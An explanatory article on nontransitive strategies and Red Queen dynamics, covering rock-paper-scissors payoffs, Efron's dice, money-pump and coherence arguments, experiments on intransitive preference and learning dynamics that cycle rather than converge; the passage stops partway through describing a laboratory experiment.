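# Nontransitive strategies and Red Queen dynamics among adaptive adversaries

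## Strategies, payoffs and the question of coherence

A set of strategies is nontransitive when it includes strategies A, B and C such that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Researchers have looked for nontransitivity in dice, animal and microbial populations, chess, competitive video games, Go programs and financial markets. It matters most where rivals keep adapting to one another, because a change that helps against one opponent can create a weakness against another. Continual adaptation that gives neither side a lasting relative gain is called Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

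The pattern also bears on whether competition weeds out agents with inconsistent preferences, a question from decision theory. Some writers expect it to, because rivals can exploit the inconsistency. The outcome is less clear when no strategy is best.

### Rock-paper-scissors as a game

A game, in the technical sense, consists of some players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing. In rock-paper-scissors the plan is a single word; in chess it would have to fix a reply to every position that could arise. The term also covers a fixed agent regarded as one such plan, and Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use it this way for neural networks. A payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for a player. Nachbar (2023),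 in *Game Theory Basics I*, sets a win at 1, a tie at 0 and a loss at −1, which yields these payoffs for the player who picks the row:

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent's payoff in each cell is the same number with the sign reversed. The two payoffs add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

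A predictable player does badly here. Nachbar recalls an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart keeps playing rock and Lisa plays paper and wins. Paper is her best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mix of opponents. If Lisa then stuck to paper, Bart's best response would be scissors, Lisa's best response to scissors would be rock, and so on without end, because for any pair of single moves at least one player would do better by switching.

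A mixed strategy, which chooses among other strategies at random with fixed probabilities, avoids this. One such strategy plays each move one time in three. Its average payoff is (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) = 0 against rock, (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) = 0 against paper, and (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0 against scissors. Against an opponent who mixes moves, the payoff is an average of these three zeros, so no opponent can win on average against the equal mixture, even one who knows its probabilities.

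Uneven mixtures lack this protection. Suppose, as in one of Nachbar's examples, that a player chooses rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 1/2. An opponent who always plays rock earns (0 × 1/6) + (−1 × 1/3) + (1 × 1/2), or 1/6 of a point per game on average. Scissors would earn the same, and paper would lose 1/3. More generally, if a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, constant rock earns *s* − *p* against that player, constant paper earns *r* − *s*, and constant scissors earns *p* − *r*. These three payoffs add up to zero, and they are all zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are equal. For any other mixture, at least one payoff is positive, so the corresponding constant choice wins on average.

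A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to use the equal mixture. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. A two-player zero-sum game also has a value, the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee whatever the second does. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0. A strategy is exploitable if some opponent can hold its average payoff below the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines *exploitability* as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. By that measure, the equal mixture scores 0, Nachbar's uneven mixture 1/6 and Bart's constant rock 1.

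The equal mixture protects a player from exploitation, but it earns 0 on average even against Bart, whom the player could beat every game by choosing paper. A player who spots a bias therefore has a reason to leave the equilibrium, but becomes exploitable by doing so. Whether repeated adjustments bring players back to the equilibrium or keep them cycling depends on how they learn.

Playing an equilibrium takes two skills, finding the right probabilities and choosing at random according to them. Recent experiments show that language models can fail at the second without failing at the first. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tested a model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots in matches of 100 games. Only the bots had the full history of both players' moves. Without instructions on how to choose, the model lost consistently. Telling it to choose randomly helped, but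 left biases that the bots could exploit. Instructing it to write out a random string and work out its move from that brought its average score to about zero, the expected score guaranteed by playing each move with equal probability.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, also tested the choice of probabilities. Six models played matching pennies, a two-option game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to mismatch. Foster raised the matcher's prize for one of the two matches to up to eight times the base prize. In equilibrium the matcher should still pick each option half the time, because the matcher's mix has to make the opponent's two options equally good, and the opponent's prizes have not changed. At the highest prize, models reasoning step by step without a randomizing tool picked the option with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies,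 compared with 96 percent for human subjects in an earlier experiment. In every reply that Foster sampled and read from two of the models, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then justified choosing a single action anyway. A random-number tool helped the models that used it. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a sample of the models' choices could earn roughly 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six, while Foster found no gain distinguishable from zero against the other two.

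### Transitive and nontransitive dominance

Here, one strategy dominates another if it wins when the two meet, or wins on average if chance plays a part. (A *strictly dominated* strategy, by contrast, does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponents do. Rock-paper-scissors has none.) Dominance is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) defines intransitivity as the failure of this condition and illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. Intransitivity does not require a full cycle, since A might only tie with C, but cycles are the striking case.

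Klimenko (2015) explains in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* that the elements of a transitive relation can be ranked by giving each a single number, so that the higher number always wins. This is impossible for a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors. Rock would need a higher number than scissors, scissors a higher number than paper, and paper a higher number than rock, so rock's number would have to be higher than itself.

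Klimenko also points out that without transitivity, the order of two strategies can depend on the opponents used to judge them, which matters a good deal when there are populations of opponents. For example, rock does better than paper against scissors (earning 1 rather than −1), but paper does better than rock against rock (earning 1 rather than 0). It therefore makes no sense to ask which of the two is better without specifying the opponents.

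Most real contests lie between a clean ranking and a pure cycle. Under Balduzzi and colleagues' strict definition, a game is transitive if the payoff between two strategies is the difference between their ratings. The strategy that does best against one opponent then does best against all of them. In a cyclic game, each strategy's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others, as in each row of the table above. A game is symmetric if both sides choose from the same strategies and swapping seats swaps the payoffs. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive component, which is the part of the results that a single rating per strategy explains, and a cyclic component, which is the rest.

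### Expected utility, coherence and the money pump

Nontransitive dominance is a relation among strategies, whereas intransitive preferences belong to a single agent who, for example, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent can have such preferences even if A, B and C never compete.

An agent maximizes expected utility if it assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and picks the action with the highest weighted average. If the seaside is worth 10 to someone, the mountains 6 and staying at home 0, that person will choose a guaranteed trip to the mountains (6) over an even chance of the seaside or home (5). The classical justification for describing agents this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) presents in *Math for AI safety* using lotteries, or probability distributions over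 outcomes. Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive, that small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged. Then there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when Σ L(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)*u*(ω), where ω runs over the outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Standard game theory takes all this for granted, because the payoffs in a game matrix are normally such utilities, as Nachbar stresses. An analyst who rejects utility functions therefore has to give up payoff functions too. Some evolutionary models don't need this assumption, because a payoff in them can be an expected number of offspring, which requires no preferences.

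Coherence means having preferences and choices that fit the maximization of some expected utility. It constrains how an agent's preferences relate to each other but puts few limits on what they are. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but wanting the visit was not incoherent. Cyclic preferences are incoherent, because if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the utility of A would have to be greater than itself. The same contradiction rules out a ranking of rock, paper and scissors.

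A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. Contract B is an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars, and contract C is an assistant professorship at 6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige outweighs the slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. The academic pays the dean 20 dollars to swap A for C, another 20 to swap C for B, and another 20 to swap B for A. The academic then holds the original contract, is 60 dollars poorer, and still prefers C.

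This version fails against an academic who knows all the offers in advance. The academic sees that taking B will lead to paying for A at the last step, prefers C to that result, and so stops at C. Gustafsson answers with a different order of offers. The academic again starts with A, and the dean first offers to end the trading if the academic pays a small fee to keep A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B, and if the academic refuses that too, C. At the last offer the academic would take C over A. Foreseeing this, the academic would take B over C at the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A with a small fee, and since the academic prefers A to B by some margin, they will accept a low enough fee. Foresight thus leads the academic to pay for a contract that was free to keep.

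Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, but others use the money pump to predict what agents will be like. Such reasoning is usually called a *coherence argument*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarizes the lesson as being that an entity whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility is liable to lose things it values. If so, adversaries can gain by finding incoherent agents and trading against them, and the agents left after enough competition should be coherent. Levine writes more cautiously that competition "may" select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. Grace separates three routes to coherence. An agent might repair its own preferences, the designers or selection procedures that produce agents might favour coherence, or coherent agents might have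 an advantage when competing with incoherent ones, which is the route that involves adaptive adversaries.

Balduzzi and colleagues observe that a nontransitive game need not have a best agent. If every strategy has a counter, competition may never settle on one agent.

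## Nontransitive dice and the difference between dominance and preference

### Efron's four dice

Dice can beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford University, designed the best-known set, and Martin Gardner made it famous in his *Scientific American* column in 1970. Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, lists the faces. The averages and winning chances follow from them:

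| Die | Faces | Average roll | Chance against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2⅔ | – | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **C** | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3⅓ | 5/9 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| **D** | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | – |

Two players each choose a die and roll it once, and the higher number wins, so choosing a die is a strategy. A beats B whenever A lands on a 4, which has probability 2/3. B always rolls 3, so it beats C whenever C lands on a 2, which also has probability 2/3. Against D, C always wins with a 6 (probability 1/3) and wins half the time with a 2 (probability 2/3), so its probability of winning is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Against A, D always wins with a 5 (probability 1/2) and wins with a 1 (probability 1/2) only if A lands on a 0 (probability 1/3), so its probability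 of winning is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and the four dice form a cycle.

The average rolls rank transitively, with C first, B and D tied, and A last. Someone who earns a dollar for every point rolled should choose C, whatever anyone else is rolling. B still beats C two times in three, because only the higher roll matters in a duel, not the margin. B wins by one point and loses by three.

Equal averages do not remove the cycles. Thorp (2006) found that dominance is still nontransitive among dice whose faces add up to the same total. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) contains the conjecture that, for random dice with equal averages and very many faces, if A beats B and B beats C, A is still about equally likely to beat C or lose to it. Mathematicians have since proved this for three dice.

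With Efron's dice, the player who picks second can always find a die that wins two times in three. That advantage disappears if both players have to pick at once. A player can then toss a coin between B and D and break even against any of the four dice, since D's good odds against A offset B's poor ones, and B's good odds against C offset D's poor ones.

### What the second player prefers

The player who picks second takes A when the opponent has B, B when the opponent has C, C when the opponent has D, and D when the opponent has A. Written as "A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A", these choices look like the cyclic preferences of the academic with three contracts.

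The player wants to win, so there are only two outcomes to rank. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the value of a choice is its probability of winning, which depends on both dice. "A against B", "B against C", "C against D" and "D against A" are each worth 2/3, so the player is indifferent among the four choices in the supposed cycle. "C against A" is worth 5/9, and "B against D" is worth 1/2. Preferences that follow these numbers cannot form a cycle. "Die A" by itself has no place in the ranking, because its value to this player depends on the die it will face.

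A reader commenting on Math with Bad Drawings' *transitivity and its failures* (2022) made the same point with three boxers. Joe Frazier beat Muhammad Ali, Ali beat George Foreman, and Foreman beat Frazier. Boxing against each opponent is a different task with its own ranking. Frazier was therefore better than Foreman against Ali, Ali was better than Frazier against Foreman, and Foreman was better than Ali against Frazier.

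A puzzle from an internet forum depends on overlooking the difference between dominance and preference. Team A loses to team B, B loses to C, and C loses to A. A bettor can win or lose one dollar on each match. The bettor therefore backs B over A, C over B, and A over C. Because the bettor would pay up to a dollar each time to back the winning team, they seem to have paid three times to get from A back to A.

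If the price is 90 cents, the bettor spends $2.70, wins three bets of a dollar each, and ends up 30 cents ahead. This is not a money pump, because the bettor has bought the winning side of three separate matches rather than traded back to an original holding. A dealer could still make money by cheating, for example by selling a ticket on B for the match against A and then applying it to the match against C. The ticket would change from a sure win to a sure loss, and the bettor would pay to get rid of it. The bettor would lose money because the ticket's terms changed, and a bettor who expected such changes would have paid less for the ticket.

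### Choosing the probable winner

The dice player and the bettor try to pick winners because the rules reward it. The cycle is harder to explain away when an agent tries to pick winners without that reward.

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) uses an example from *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019). A fund manager promises a reward for picking whichever of three portfolios does best over the coming year. Their returns are independent. Portfolio A yields 4 million dollars with probability 2/3 and 1 million otherwise. B yields 3 million for certain. C yields 5 million with probability 1/3 and 2 million otherwise. All three average 3 million. A outperforms B with probability 2/3, and B outperforms C with probability 2/3. C outperforms A whenever C yields 5 million, and also when C yields 2 million and A yields 1 million, so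 its chance is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

As long as there is a reward, this is the dice game again. Suppose the broker earns the reward if the final portfolio outperforms the one last given up. A broker who starts with A might pay to swap it for C, which gives a 5/9 chance of the reward, and pay again to swap C for B, which raises the chance to 2/3. Swapping B for A would leave the chance at 2/3, so the broker has no reason to pay for it and stops trading.

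Now suppose there is no reward. The agent keeps whatever its portfolio yields, and still prefers the portfolio that will probably do better. The possible returns all lie at least a million dollars apart, so a fee of less than a million never changes which of two portfolios comes out ahead. The agent will therefore pay 900,000 dollars to swap A for C, another 900,000 to swap C for B, and another 900,000 to swap B for A. It has then paid 2.7 million dollars to get back A, which yields 3 million on average. If the offers come in Gustafsson's order, with the fee for keeping A first, even an agent with foresight would pay 900,000 dollars to keep a portfolio it already owned.

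These preferences really are intransitive, because the agent chooses among the same three portfolios each time and what it receives does not depend on which one it turned down.

### Defences of cyclic choice

Researchers have disputed for decades whether such preferences are irrational. Butler and Pogrebna cite John Pratt's 1972 criticism of probable-winner preferences as unreasonable, but side with Colin Blyth, who took a different view that year. They point out that businesses pay people for outperforming an alternative. A manager who reasons that A beats B and B beats C, and therefore picks A over C, has a 4/9 chance of the reward instead of 5/9. They add that no utility theory with a transitivity axiom comes with a warning that it excludes such preferences. The example is correct, but the manager's mistake is about probabilities. A manager who wants the reward and knows the odds picks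 C over A, and can do so with transitive preferences.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?*, describe several contexts in which a reflective person might choose intransitively. In one, somebody chooses for a group by a rule with an ethical justification. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. In another, the value of the chosen option depends on the option rejected. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the classical money pump does not apply to such comparative choices. The example of the broker with the reward supports this, because each swap also changes the comparison. Their argument does not protect an agent who only keeps the returns from the money pump, unless that agent also cares about the rejected portfolio, for example out of regret.

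Poddiakov calls Efron's dice "objectively intransitive" and argues that with such options it is the transitive chooser who falls into the money pump. His evidence includes a classroom exercise in which a teacher named Howard had students who bet money on the assumption that one of the dice had to be the best. The students made a costly mistake in assuming that dominance among the dice was transitive, but there was nothing wrong with their preference for winning over losing.

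Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives an example of cyclic preferences that involves no opponent. Fred can have pizza for 2 dollars, spaghetti for 4 or saltimbocca for 6. A difference of two dollars hardly matters to him, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. A difference of four dollars does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann assigns each step up in quality a gain of 0.3 for taste and subtracts only 0.001 for the higher price, which leaves a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 for the money saved, a net gain of 0.199. The cycle arises because doubling the price difference far more than doubles its weight. Baumann concludes that rational agents must have transitive preferences when they compare options by a single criterion, or by several that all work linearly, and that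 Fred, who meets neither condition, is not irrational.

Fred's preferences are understandable, but they can still cost him money. He could buy the pizza, pay 2 dollars to exchange it for spaghetti, and pay 2 more to exchange that for saltimbocca. He would then prefer to switch back to pizza with a refund of 3.90 dollars, as long as the missing 10 cents are too little to change his preference. He would end up with the pizza he started with and 10 cents less, and would be willing to make the same trades again.

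Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, mention that cycles can also leave a person unable to choose from more than two options. Fred, for example, always likes some other lunch better. A probable-winner chooser can avoid this problem by picking the portfolio most likely to come first out of three, which is A, with a chance of 4/9, compared with 3/9 for C and 2/9 for B. But adding B to the menu then changes the choice from C to A, since C is the probable winner when only A and C are available.

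### Two replies

Defenders of transitivity can include the menu in the description of each option. "C, having turned down A" is then a different option from "C, having turned down B", and the apparent cycle disappears. This is the right description for the dice player and the broker with a reward. But if every change of menu created a new option, no option would come up twice, so no pattern of choices could violate transitivity. A sensible restriction is to treat two options as different only if the agent cares about the difference. The cycle then remains for an agent who just keeps the money.

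The other reply is that cyclic preferences are costly to act on. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, imagines Jones, who prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. Like Gustafsson's academic, she could avoid a simple money pump by looking ahead. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this with a seller who makes exactly three offers, repeating any that Jones refuses. Refusing no longer secures the original pint, and if Jones reasons backwards from the last offer, she accepts all three. Dougherty objects that this argument requires Jones to trust that she would choose rationally at stages she could reach only by choosing irrationally.

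Dougherty's own pump avoids the problem by giving Jones one pint of each flavour. The seller offers strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Jones prefers to accept each offer, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts them all, she again has one pint of each flavour, but less money. The pump works only if her preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she owns, and if no decision influences the others. Dougherty concedes that someone with cyclic preferences over single pints but transitive preferences over larger amounts would escape. The agent with the portfolios would not escape if it owned one of each, because whatever it holds both before and after a swap cancels out of the comparison.

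Even a successful pump of this kind does not fully establish transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C also violates transitivity. To cover this case, Gustafsson's extension replaces the three options with lotteries and adds a principle of dominance.

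### What people do in experiments

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that people could have intransitive preferences. He used five gambles, the first of which offered a 7/24 chance of 5 dollars. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of 4 dollars. A person who ignores small differences in probability will take the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but may take the better chance when choosing between the first and the last. Eight students, selected from 18 volunteers by a preliminary test, chose between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time.

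Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that choices can form a cycle by this measure without any intransitive preference behind them. They describe an academic adviser who always prefers the nearest meeting place. On Mondays the nearest is the alumni centre, followed by the library and the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, even though the ranking on any given day is transitive.

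They propose a different test. If a person always has a transitive ranking, even one that changes over time, the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of choosing B over C, minus that of choosing A over C, cannot exceed 1. The adviser passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 70 percent of the time, would fail with 1.1, despite looking more consistent.

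By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students showed statistically significant violations of transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no preselection. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. One student showed significant violations in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. They also reanalysed 107 earlier data sets that pooled many participants and found significant violations in four, no more than chance would produce. In an earlier study of birds, however, four of the 12 showed significant violations.

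Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues that this test can also miss intransitive preferences. If a third of a group have a cycle in one direction, a third have the opposite cycle and a third are transitive, the opposite cycles can cancel out, and the group passes the test. Birnbaum's alternative uses repeated choices to separate stable preferences from random errors and estimates how common each pattern is.

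Butler and Pogrebna's data suit this method because each of their 100 participants made every choice twice. They built 11 sets of three lotteries. In most sets, the lotteries form a cycle in which each is more likely than not to pay more than the next. In one set, lottery X pays 15 pounds with probability 2/3 and 3 pounds otherwise, Y pays 10 pounds for certain, and Z pays 27 pounds with probability 1/3 and 5 pounds otherwise. In the first round, 59 participants made cyclic choices in this set. Random switching between transitive rankings can produce cycles at most 8/27 (about 30 percent) of the time, a result Butler and Pogrebna credit to Rubinstein and Segal.

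X probably outperforms Y, Y probably outperforms Z, and Z probably outperforms X, but all 59 participants showed the opposite cycle, preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Twenty-six of them repeated it in the second round, and nobody showed the probable-winner cycle both times. Birnbaum estimates that 51 percent of participants truly had the cyclic preferences in this set, although the error model fits it badly. In two other sets, where the fit is good, the estimates are 34 and 38 percent. The average over all 11 sets is 18 percent, higher than in earlier studies, and Birnbaum finds the pattern more consistent with people trying to avoid regret. Some intransitive preferences therefore seem to be real, at least for lotteries designed to bring them out, but they don't follow the cycle in which the lotteries outperform one another.

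### Inferences that fail

The dice player shows that a cycle of dominance need not produce a cycle of preference. Preferences can also form a cycle where there is no dominance at all. Baumann imagines a man called Kurt who, on taste alone, prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Baumann considers Kurt irrational, unlike Fred, but the fruits do not compete, so none dominates another.

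Losing a game is also different from falling into a money pump. Bart Simpson always plays rock and loses to paper, but his preferences may still be coherent if he wants to win and wrongly expects scissors. Gustafsson's academic has cyclic preferences but could still play the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors and be safe from exploitation there. A rival who finds the counter to a strategy has found a weakness in the strategy, but would need further evidence to conclude that the loser has cyclic preferences, such as a series of trades that the loser keeps accepting with full knowledge of the terms.

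## Why learners circle in rock-paper-scissors

If two players each switch entirely to whatever beats the other's last move, their play goes in circles. Most learners adapt more gradually, shifting some of their play towards whatever has been working. Gradual adaptation can still produce a cycle, and whether the cycle dies out depends on the payoffs and the learning rule.

### Growth in proportion to success

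In one example, members of a large population each stick to one move and meet at random. At the start, 40 percent play rock, 30 percent paper and 30 percent scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. If players copy successful moves, or successful players leave more offspring, paper spreads at the expense of scissors. Once paper is more common than scissors, rock loses on average and declines. Once paper is also more common than rock, scissors starts to recover. A surplus of scissors later favours rock, which brings the population back to where it began. This happens even if no player looks ahead or knows the rules.

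The replicator equation describes the process exactly. If *x* is a strategy's share of the population, *f* its average payoff against the current population and *F* the average payoff of the whole population, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *F*).

A strategy's share grows in proportion to its present size and to the difference between its payoff and the average. In the example, paper's share grows by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 per unit of time, and scissors' share shrinks at the same rate.

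Suppose a win is worth *w*, a loss −*l* and a tie 0, and let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population. Rock's average payoff is *ws* − *lp*, paper's is *wr* − *ls*, and scissors' is *wp* − *lr*. The population average is (*w* − *l*)(*rp* + *ps* + *sr*), because whenever two different moves meet, one player gets *w* and the other −*l*.

The product *rps* is largest when the three shares are equal and falls to zero as any move dies out, so it shows whether the population is approaching the equal mixture. Its proportional growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three moves, which is (*w* − *l*)(1 − 3(*rp* + *ps* + *sr*)). The second factor is zero at the equal mixture and positive everywhere else, so away from that mixture the sign of *w* − *l* determines whether the product rises or falls. If *w* > *l*, the product keeps rising and the population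 spirals inward to the equal mixture. If *w* = *l*, the product stays constant and the population follows a closed loop whose size depends on where it started. If *w* < *l*, the product falls and the population spirals outward, with each move in turn almost taking over and then almost vanishing.

The difference comes from ties, because the most common move meets itself most often. When a win adds more than a loss subtracts, a tie is worse than the average of a win and a loss, so the extra ties hurt the most common move. When a loss subtracts more than a win adds, a tie is better than that average, so the extra ties help. In the population with 40 percent rock, rock earns exactly the average if *w* and *l* are both 1. It earns 0.03 less than the average if *w* is 2 and *l* is 1, and 0.03 more if *w* is 1 and *l* is 2.

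Game theorists therefore distinguish stable from unstable versions of rock-paper-scissors. The ordinary zero-sum game lies exactly on the border between them.

### Averages that settle and play that does not

Learners that remember past moves may still circle. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes fictitious play as the first of many learning rules with such a guarantee.

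The guarantee covers how often each move has been played, but the moves can still cycle. Suppose that both players open with rock, and that each keeps to a move until another would do strictly better against the opponent's past moves. Both then play paper for 3 rounds, scissors for 6, rock for 9 and paper for 12, with each run three rounds longer than the last. After 100 runs, counting the opening rock as the first, each player has played rock 5,050 times (34.0 percent), scissors 4,950 times (33.3 percent) and paper 4,851 times (32.7 percent). The final run lasted 297 rounds. Someone betting each round that a player would repeat the previous move would have lost only 99 times in almost 15,000 rounds.

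Modern learning theory usually measures success by regret, which is the average payoff the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the average payoff the player received. A no-regret rule brings regret to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponents do. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) analyse a large family of such rules, called "follow the regularized leader". The player adds up what each move would have earned so far and picks the mixture of moves with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which usually favours spreading play over all the moves. With one standard penalty, based on entropy, the player's probabilities obey the replicator equation, which also describes an evolving population.

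If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play must be close to an equilibrium. Suppose each has regret of at most 0.01 per round, and one has earned an average of *u* per round and the other −*u*. No fixed move would have earned the first player more than *u* + 0.01 per round or the second more than −*u* + 0.01. The best replies to the two players' average mixtures therefore earn a combined 0.02 at most. In rock-paper-scissors, a best reply never earns less than 0, so an opponent could win at most 0.02 per round against either average mixture.

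Mertikopoulos and his co-authors prove that current play, by contrast, almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often, if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every move. This happens under the replicator version in rock-paper-scissors because the product of the two players' six probabilities never changes. The product is largest at the equilibrium, so players who start elsewhere never get there. It is zero if any probability is zero, so they cannot settle on a single move either. The theorem holds even if the two players use different penalties. Play converges if the game's only equilibrium has each player choosing a single move. If the equilibria use only some of the moves, the unused moves fade out and play keeps cycling among the rest.

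This proof assumes that learners adjust continuously. Learners who adjust in separate steps can drift outward, because a step along the tangent of a loop ends slightly outside it. Milionis and colleagues cite work in which play diverges or becomes chaotic even though its averages converge.

With other learning rules, current play can converge in zero-sum games instead of circling. An optimistic learner treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. An extra-gradient learner takes a trial step, then uses the payoffs there to choose its real step from the original position.

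### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Convergence to equilibrium is harder to guarantee in games that are not zero-sum. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that, given certain definitions, at least one game has no learning rule that converges to its Nash equilibria from every starting point.

A rule here is a deterministic, continuous function from the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones. It must keep players at any equilibrium they reach. The rule converges if every combination of mixed strategies can be given a height that varies continuously, falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium, and is the same for all equilibria that are connected to one another.

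The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors, published by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in 1986, whose equilibria form a closed ring. The space of all pairs of mixed strategies has no hole. If play ran downhill into the ring from every starting point, the rule would continuously shrink the whole space into ever narrower bands around the ring. Each band has a hole, and this kind of continuous shrinking cannot create one.

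A rule can fail to converge in the theorem's sense even if every path ends at an equilibrium. In the paper's example, every point in a disc drifts straight up until it reaches the rim, where it stays. Yet a series of tiny disturbances could push a point along the rim from the top of the disc to the bottom, from where it would cross the disc again. No suitable height exists, because the whole rim would have to be at the same height, while a point that crosses from near the bottom of the rim to near the top would have to go downhill. The theorem therefore rules out a robust kind of convergence, which small errors cannot turn into a cycle.

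This result does not apply to ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which has a single equilibrium. Almost all games are nondegenerate, meaning among other things that their equilibria are isolated points, and for these the paper constructs a rule that converges. The rule moves players straight toward one chosen equilibrium, so they have to know that equilibrium in advance, and nobody has an efficient method for finding equilibria in general. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a convergent rule that was also easy to compute locally, then finding equilibria would be easy too.

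Random rules also fall outside the theorem. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long. The theorem covers rules with memory, such as optimistic learning, only under further assumptions. Settling for approximate equilibria does not always avoid the theorem. The 2022 version of the paper extends the result to approximate equilibria in which each player could still gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. This extension covers a range of games close to the original one, but it assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium.

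### Stable and unstable games in the laboratory

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) tested whether people circle as the theory predicts, using 11 sessions with groups of eight students. Each student chose a mixture of the three moves by clicking on a triangle, and earned the payoff of that mixture against the group's average. Colours on the triangle showed what every mixture would currently earn. Each period lasted 180 seconds.

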